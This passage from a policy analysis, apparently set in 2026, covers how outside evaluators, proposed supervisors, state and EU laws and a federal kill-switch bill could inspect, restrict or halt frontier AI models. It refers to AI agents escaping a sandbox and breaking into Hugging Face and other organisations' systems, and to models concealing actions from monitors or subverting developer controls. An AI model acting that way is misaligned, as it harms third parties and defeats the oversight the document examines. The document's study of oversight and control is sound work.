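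Private evaluators publish more of their own findings. METR released summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Neither kind of tester can hold back a model, but a government can. Fortune (2026) reports that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 and split it into restricted tiers.

Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally, such as the research models behind the Hugging Face break-in. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test some internal models and read their step-by-step reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which confidential evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over it. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether models deceive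 their developers, warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders might soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under control.

### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. An outside reviewer judges the company's argument, which takes less work than building an independent one but makes it easier to overlook anything the company left out.

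METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. That section relied on internal tests, monitoring data and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. For a 2025 pilot review, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees.

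The review of the February report had some influence. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated version anticipated. But the review appeared in May, too late to affect the decisions the report defended, though it could still improve the company's published reasoning. METR's reviews of two sections of the August report followed in October and November.

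Anthropic's policy seldom requires such reviews. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy mandates an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar. The model would have to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that could threaten international security. If both conditions were met, the reviewer would check whether the redactions changed the report's conclusions.

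The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, which makes outside scrutiny less dependent on those conditions. It also has a say in who the reviewers are, which makes it harder for management to pick a sympathetic one. But this doesn't give the reviewers any power to stop a model.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a stronger rule, that every frontier developer should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports.

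### The September pledge and Anthropic's evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and ask staff about odd results. They might notice something like the agents' messages of late May, which no tester working from outside the company would have known to ask about.

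Negotiations over publication were difficult. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a software flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

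Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture might still do careful work, but in a dispute with Anthropic it could lose the joint business as well as the assessment fee.

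METR's arrangement, announced on 15 October, is more independent. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot block METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

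METR accepts access and computing credits from developers but no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could withstand losing a developer's goodwill more easily than a small contractor could, though it would still lose the access that developer provides.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people can read only a fraction of what a large developer produces. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process, and he wanted the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities.

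### OpenAI's four assessors

The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower. Each covers a particular question for a limited time:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower subject than the broad survey METR had proposed.
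- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and must approve the staff who take part. They can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including its raw reasoning, but cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious limit after the Hugging Face break-in, because internal models may be the ones the public most needs to know about. Transluce cannot halt a release itself, but its full findings go directly to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which can.

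Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish two reports. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of that agreement. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee could therefore hardly use this route to report a problem confidentially.

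The broadcaster also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

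OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors may ask to speak to more employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the programme to the White House accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

The table places the main arrangements on the scale.

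| Outsider | What they can inspect | What they can publish | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | Models to which developers give them early access | The UK institute reports some findings itself; OpenAI summarises others | Publishing |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves | Inspecting |
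| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute | Publishing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with limits on employees' statements | Publishing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests | Findings on released models, with redactions | Advising, through the board committee |

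### A supervisor in place of an evaluator

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each developer, with an employee's access, its own funding and, unlike outside evaluators, the authority to halt certain actions. They call this team a supervisor because they consider an evaluator who can only inspect and publish to be just an auditor.

All participating developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company paid its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit for each step. Transluce can take disputes about its conditions to executives and the board committee, but its published terms set no deadlines and name no one outside OpenAI's structure who could settle a dispute.

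If these steps failed, someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short, published list:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set capability level;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment.

The third item would have been relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the supervisor had known that the agents could get out. A power to refuse permission helps little when the company believes its sandbox is secure and never asks. The supervisor would therefore also need the right to interrupt work already under way. The paper's suggested rules include a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, followed by a fast appeal.

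The design of that body is the weakest part of the proposal. It would have five to seven members, and the term sheet describes it as neither a regulator nor an evaluator of models. It would judge companies' public answers about who holds control, but it would also have to decide whether an emergency stop should continue, which requires technical evidence and the authority to impose a decision. The term sheet limits each contributor to 20% of the funding, so the body would need at least five contributors, and Anthropic and OpenAI could not set it up alone.

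The proposal could begin without a new law if a company signed a contract giving the supervisor these powers, much as Anthropic has already agreed terms for METR's access. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish who holds which powers, and leave the contract for later. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends.

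### The comparison with bank supervision

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, but the examiners have powers that METR lacks. A bank supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. It can freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw the bank's licence. The state or an industry levy funds this work, so a bank cannot end it by refusing to pay. Supervisors mostly use the mild measures, which work because the bank knows stronger ones could follow.

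Bank supervision is also a precedent for starting with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread. It published what it found and suspended or expelled members that failed. Statute took over this role only later. The members had a strong reason to cooperate, however, because a panic at one bank could spread to the others. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing a catastrophe, but they can also gain customers when a rival is delayed.

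The failure of Credit Suisse shows that formal powers may not be enough. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had expressed concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its broad powers. But Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA afterwards said that its powers also needed strengthening.

This complicates the earlier calculation, in which an official who pays nothing for idle chips would halt a run at any alarm. Supervisors may bear none of the financial cost and still fear blame for a needless stop. Suppose such a stop would cost a supervisor 10 points of reputation and a missed disaster would cost 40. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the supervisor does better by stopping only when 40p is greater than 10(1 − p), or

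p > 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%.

In the night alarm example, stopping was worthwhile for society when the chance of disaster was above 0.4%. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and someone else to review them. If this raised a supervisor's expected penalty for missing a disaster to 190 points, the supervisor's threshold for stopping would fall to 5%, still above society's. The figures are invented, but they show why an outside supervisor may be too timid as well as too strict.

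A supervisor might find it easier to stop an AI model than to close a bank. Withdrawing a bank's licence can cause the collapse the supervisor hopes to prevent, whereas a developer can usually survive a delay to one training run and move its chips to other work. But bank supervisors can rely partly on published measures such as the capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its lending. No comparable number exists for how dangerous a model is, so a developer would find it easier than a bank would to contest an order to stop.

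### Objections to an outside stop

Outsiders may lack the knowledge to use a veto well. The Hugging Face investigation had three outside researchers, who spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A permanent team would know more than occasional visitors, and limiting its powers to a short list of actions would reduce the damage from its mistakes. But many people qualified for the work have worked for a developer or will do so, which makes it hard to find people who are both expert and independent.

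Developers also worry about leaks, and evaluators are attractive targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they obtained no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the developer's own devices and premises, as METR does at Anthropic. But this objection applies mainly to giving evaluators access, because once they can read a company's internal records, they don't need to see many more secrets to have the power to stop a run.

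A supervisor might also come to share the outlook of the company it supervises. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions before both companies collapsed. They suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays its pension. Their remedies include fixed terms, declarations of interest and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor and the developer. With a common fund, no single company would pay the supervisor directly, but the industry would still pay it, and it would still depend on the developer for information.

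Dividing authority could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. After an accident, the company could blame the supervisor for letting the model through, and the supervisor could blame the company for building it. A clear rule that the company remains responsible for every release, even if the supervisor doesn't object, would reduce this problem. The supervisor would be separately responsible for ignoring evidence of danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording who made each decision and who challenged it, though they accept that a complex failure may not trace back to one person.

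The hardest problem is that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a developer facing a stop that might set its work back by years could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. They also suggest that the stops take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign is not bound alone.

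These measures would discourage developers from withdrawing but would not prevent it. They would also do little about a developer that never signs, particularly one with its own money and chips. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and regard the contract as a way to gain experience while legislators write a law. The Decoder reported that Amodei had already called in June for an agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks. A developer could not escape such an agency by cancelling a contract.

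## When governments can order a restriction or shutdown

A government can impose obligations on a developer that has signed no contract, but most of the laws written for frontier AI models don't authorize any official to stop a model. Legislators have tried three approaches: holding companies to their published frameworks, requiring incident reports or audits, and letting an official order a restriction or shutdown. California, New York and Illinois rely on frameworks and reports, and Illinois also requires audits. The European Union can have a model removed from its market, and two bills in the US Congress would create powers to stop a model.

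### Frameworks, reports and audits in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The strictest duties fall on large developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that covers their danger thresholds, safeguards and incident response. Two later laws use almost the same definitions: New York's RAISE Act, as finalized in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

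| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
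| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Official who can halt a model | None | None | None |

In all three states, a developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report.

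The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts if it subverts the developer's controls and materially increases such a risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in to California, since nobody seems to have been hurt.

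The deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, has good reason to believe that one has occurred. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to notice that its models had entered other organisations' systems, and no deadline would have started during that time. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous research model only if the company had already recognised the danger.

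Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must assess, among other things, whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An audit could reveal that management routinely ignores a safety officer's decisions. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether its models are safe, and cannot order a restriction or shutdown.

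Legislators in California and New York had sought stronger powers than those now in law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required shutdown mechanisms, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version contains neither the prohibition nor the injunction power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*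 (2026).

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but neither law lets officials reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

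A company might promise in its framework to withdraw any model that gives attackers substantial help against power grids. Before these laws, breaking that promise risked little more than the company's reputation. SB 53 makes the breach a violation, so the Attorney General can sue for a penalty even though the state didn't choose the trigger for withdrawal.

Much depends on how the company words the promise. If it promises to withdraw a model only when a safety committee finds that the model has crossed a threshold, the duty may never arise, because the committee may never make that finding. The Attorney General would then have to prove that the company had failed to follow its own procedure. A company that writes that it "may" withdraw a model does not break that promise by keeping the model available. The laws thus give companies a reason to avoid precise triggers, which are the most useful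 in an emergency. A company can also put its more specific promises in a second document, which may leave it unclear whether the law covers them, as with OpenAI's two frameworks.

The company can also amend the promise. California, New York and Illinois require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No official has to approve the change, and the company can act on it immediately. If the company deletes its promise about power grids on 1 March, it can keep selling the model and has until 31 March to publish the new text and its reasons.

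The Attorney General could still sue over a breach that occurred before 1 March. For conduct during the rest of the month, the state might argue that the old framework remained binding until the company published the new one on its website. SB 53 doesn't settle this point, but it forbids the company to make materially misleading statements about its compliance in the meantime. The state can't enforce the old promise against conduct after publication. The main effect of the law is that the company has to disclose the change publicly and give reasons.

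The penalties are also small compared with the cost of withdrawing a popular model. A hypothetical company with revenue of $100 million a day would take in enough to cover the $1 million maximum penalty in about 14 minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a repeated violation in about 43. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the Attorney General might count each day or each broken promise separately. A lawsuit could also frighten customers and investors, which may matter more to the company than the fine.

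### Powers in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models and stricter ones on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American states. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A case that ends with a model's withdrawal would typically go through four steps:

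1. The Commission requests documents and information. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make such an offer legally binding.
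4. The Commission can request that the company comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The dialogue is optional. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, while for a restriction, withdrawal or recall the Act states only that the measure must be necessary and appropriate. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though it can shorten this period in an emergency.

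A company that refuses the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company earning $100 million a day, the maximum fine would be about $1.1 billion, or eleven days' revenue. A fine of that size gives it a much stronger reason to comply than any of the state penalties.

Published frameworks have some legal weight in Europe as well. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of the most capable models to write and follow a safety framework. Companies that adhere to the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The code also sets a two-day deadline for a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

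It is unclear whether the Commission has opened a formal case since August. A withdrawal in the first few months would be surprising because other steps usually come first. The power is also limited to the European market, so it may not have covered the research models behind the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never intended to sell.

The United Kingdom has no law that lets an official halt a frontier model because of its capabilities. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let authorities order a provider to suspend a service offered to the public if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they also don't cover internal models.

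### The AI Kill Switch Act

The voluntary White House accord gave US officials no power to stop a model, so a specific federal power to do so would need a new law. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices, but only if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt a new model because it had no earnings that year, but the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions annually.

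Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down. The department would write these rules within 90 days of the bill's enactment. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures resemble the range of protective actions O'Brien and colleagues described.

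The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would qualify, if it happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
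- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure.

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order. The order must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because officials would have no direct access to its servers. Officials could then verify compliance through audits and inspections.

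The appeal procedure favours keeping the order in force. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as denied. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. If a company defies an order, the department could, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Even the maximum is only a fifth of the invented company's daily revenue, so the company might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. However, the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

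The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for lifting it. The Secretary must report to Congress on what prompted the order, but the bill sets no deadline for that report. The same gaps made several of the companies' own pauses hard to assess.

The bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the agents left the test once they attacked another company. But the bill doesn't specify when a test ends, and it would be better to settle that before an emergency.

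As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends. If Congress doesn't, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could therefore issue an order before the harm occurs, and the order could apply to a model still in training. The bill would also move frontier safety regulation in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that in November one of the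 bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep state laws where they protect the public better, but she had not yet published the text.

### A model that helps attack power grids

Suppose on a Monday, researchers demonstrate that a model on sale in the United States and Europe gives skilled attackers substantial help in breaking into the systems that control power grids. No attack has happened yet. The developer promised in its framework to withdraw such a model, but it thinks its filters are good enough and keeps selling the model. Assume all the state laws are fully in force and Congress has passed the Kill Switch Act.

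The developer may not have to report anything to the states. The states' definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but helping a human attacker doesn't clearly qualify. The Attorney General of any of the three states could sue over the broken promise. The developer might answer that the law enforces only promises about catastrophic risks, and that this promise goes further. If the state won, it would get money, probably many months later. SB 53 leaves other state laws intact, and one of them might support an injunction, but the Attorney General would have to find a suitable law and persuade a judge. In Illinois, the next yearly audit should report the broken promise.

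The Commission is in a better position because serious disruption of critical infrastructure is among the dangers the AI Act addresses. It could demand information the same day, evaluate the model and then request its withdrawal. In an urgent case this might take days or weeks, although nobody has yet tested how fast the Commission can act. American attackers could keep using the model both before and after a European withdrawal.

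The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order on Monday only by finding that a covered incident had already occurred. A demonstration by researchers may count as structured testing. If customers were already getting such help, the department could argue that the model was disobeying its developer's instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. The developer could reply that a model that obeys a malicious customer isn't pursuing a goal of its own. The department's case would be much stronger after an attack that caused $100 million in damage, but the power is meant to prevent such attacks.

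| Who could act | Earliest step | Could they force a withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|
| A state Attorney General | A lawsuit within days or weeks, with a result much later | No; the frontier laws provide only for penalties |
| European Commission | A request for information on Monday | Yes, in Europe, with the threat of a large fine |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, if the bill passes | An order on Monday if a covered incident has occurred | Yes, but the legal basis is doubtful before an attack |
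| Secretary of Commerce, if the FRONTIER Act passes | An order once the risk is imminent | Probably; the power concerns a company's AI development |
| UK government | A request to the developer | No |
| Chinese authorities, if the service is public in China | An order once they find a serious violation | Yes, in China |

The US government's fastest way to restrict or shut down an AI model today may be an export control directive like the one against Claude Fable 5, although export control powers were not written for this purpose.

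### Whether governments should hold this power

The best argument for letting governments order a restriction or shutdown is that they can act when a company knows about a danger and refuses to, perhaps because others would bear most of the harm. In the power grid example, an elected government answers to the people who would lose their electricity. It can also bind every developer in its territory, so a cautious company would not lose customers to a rival that ignores the same danger. The power can work even without an order, because a company that expects one may prefer to restrict its model voluntarily and choose the least disruptive way to do it.

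*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a way to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But the bill wouldn't allow an order based on a dangerous capability alone, and it would allow one if a system concealed even a minor action from a monitor. If many models sometimes evade their monitors in ordinary use, the Secretary could have grounds to act against almost any large developer and could choose which one.

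That choice makes political misuse possible. The president can dismiss the Secretary at will, and the Secretary could be harsher on a company that had criticised the administration. The duty to consult two other officials is a weak safeguard, since they serve the same president. Judicial review offers more protection, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. If orders expired after two weeks unless a judge approved them, the government could still act within hours, and an abusive order would do less damage.

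Honest officials can make mistakes too, especially if they have to decide from a single report. If a company earning $100 million a day took the full 48 hours to appeal and the Secretary took the full five days to answer, a mistaken shutdown would last a week and cost the company about $700 million. Its customers would also have losses, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses that depend on a model. A milder first order would reduce the losses for both.

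A more basic limitation is that governments can be slow to learn about incidents. The Secretary could sign an order within minutes of learning about one, but the Kill Switch Act gives the company 15 days to report it. New York and Illinois allow only three days, and OpenAI's own rule is that staff should pause a suspicious run after 30 minutes. A government therefore can't replace an engineer who can stop a system at night. Its power is more useful in a dispute that lasts for days, if someone tells it about the danger.

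Officials may also be unwilling to act. President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that strict regulation could bankrupt the industry, WLRN reports. Yet his administration had already forced the withdrawal of two models in June. Even without a shutdown law, officials can stop models by using powers written for other purposes. The Commerce Department disclosed no specific finding when it forced the June withdrawals, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress.

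## How developers try to agree on shared triggers

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow its own pace but not that of its rivals. If one company alone stops work on a dangerous model, it could lose its lead while a less careful competitor builds a similar model a few months later. Some developers therefore want shared triggers, conditions under which several companies would stop together. They have discussed many such triggers but have not publicly agreed on any.

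### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally strong companies each have to choose between pausing and proceeding, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, on a scale invented for illustration.

| | The rival pauses | The rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The company proceeds | 4 | 1 |

If its rival pauses, a company gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by pausing. If its rival proceeds, the company gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by pausing. Each company therefore proceeds whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI developers.

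A company that is certain its rival will pause still gains by proceeding, so trust doesn't solve this problem. A penalty for proceeding does, if it is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, proceeding alone is worth 2.5 and proceeding together is worth −0.5, so a company does better by pausing whatever its rival does. Somebody also has to detect violations, and if inspectors catch only half of the violators, the penalty must be greater than 2.

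Now suppose that the main danger is an accident that would hurt both companies, such as a model escaping its developer's control. This risk reduces the value of proceeding alone from 4 to 2. A company now prefers to pause if its rival pauses (3 against 2), but still prefers to proceed if its rival proceeds. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 3q on average and proceeding is worth 2q + (1 − q), so pausing is the better choice when

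3q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 1/2.

Verification can solve this second problem without any penalty. If an inspection raises each company's confidence in the other from 40% to 60%, both companies change their decisions. The same inspection would not change either company's decision in the first game.

Verification can also partly replace a penalty if a company can resume work as soon as it catches its rival cheating. In the first game, suppose one company secretly keeps working during a six-month pause and the other finds out after two months. The cheat earns 4 for two months and 1 for the other four, an average of 2, which is less than the 3 it would have earned by keeping the agreement. The cheat comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than four months. This assumes that the cheat loses its advantage once the other company resumes, which may be wrong if a better model speeds up the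 development of the next one.

The companies describe themselves as willing to pause if their rivals do. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has complained of having to pause some of its work, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. But a company that would prefer to continue while its rivals paused would have reason to make the same statements, since it gains whenever a rival pauses. A better test would be whether a company accepts inspections and penalties that would bind it too.

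Neither version explains why OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work alone in 2026, since both versions assign a value of 0 to pausing alone. One reason they did so is that real pauses can be short or narrow, and much of the computing power can move to other work. Investors may not object either. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to CNBC figures cited in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. One day's share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay reveals little about what a year-long one would cost.

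### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which makes one developer's failed test a trigger for the others. Felstead describes five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive a notice and pause their work on similar models.
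4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds defined in advance.

Suppose the scheme had been in force on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. If that doubt had counted as a failed test, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had to stop work on any model with similar abilities. They might have argued that their own models were weaker or better protected, so somebody would have had to decide which models were "similar".

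A company that declares its model dangerous normally holds back only itself, which gives it a reason to avoid the declaration. The scheme weakens that incentive by requiring rivals to pause as well, so the company doesn't fall behind them. But a developer with excellent safeguards would have to stop because of a competitor's model, and it would have reason to dispute every declaration.

In July, something like the notification step happened without any agreement, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic checked its own tests in response. But nobody could have required Anthropic to check, and it stopped its cybersecurity evaluations because of what it found in those tests.

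### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law exists to prevent the kind of agreement in which competitors stop developing a product. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they normally condemn an agreement to limit output, such as a joint pause, as illegal "per se", without considering its justification.

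The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause, in Felstead's analysis:

- If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
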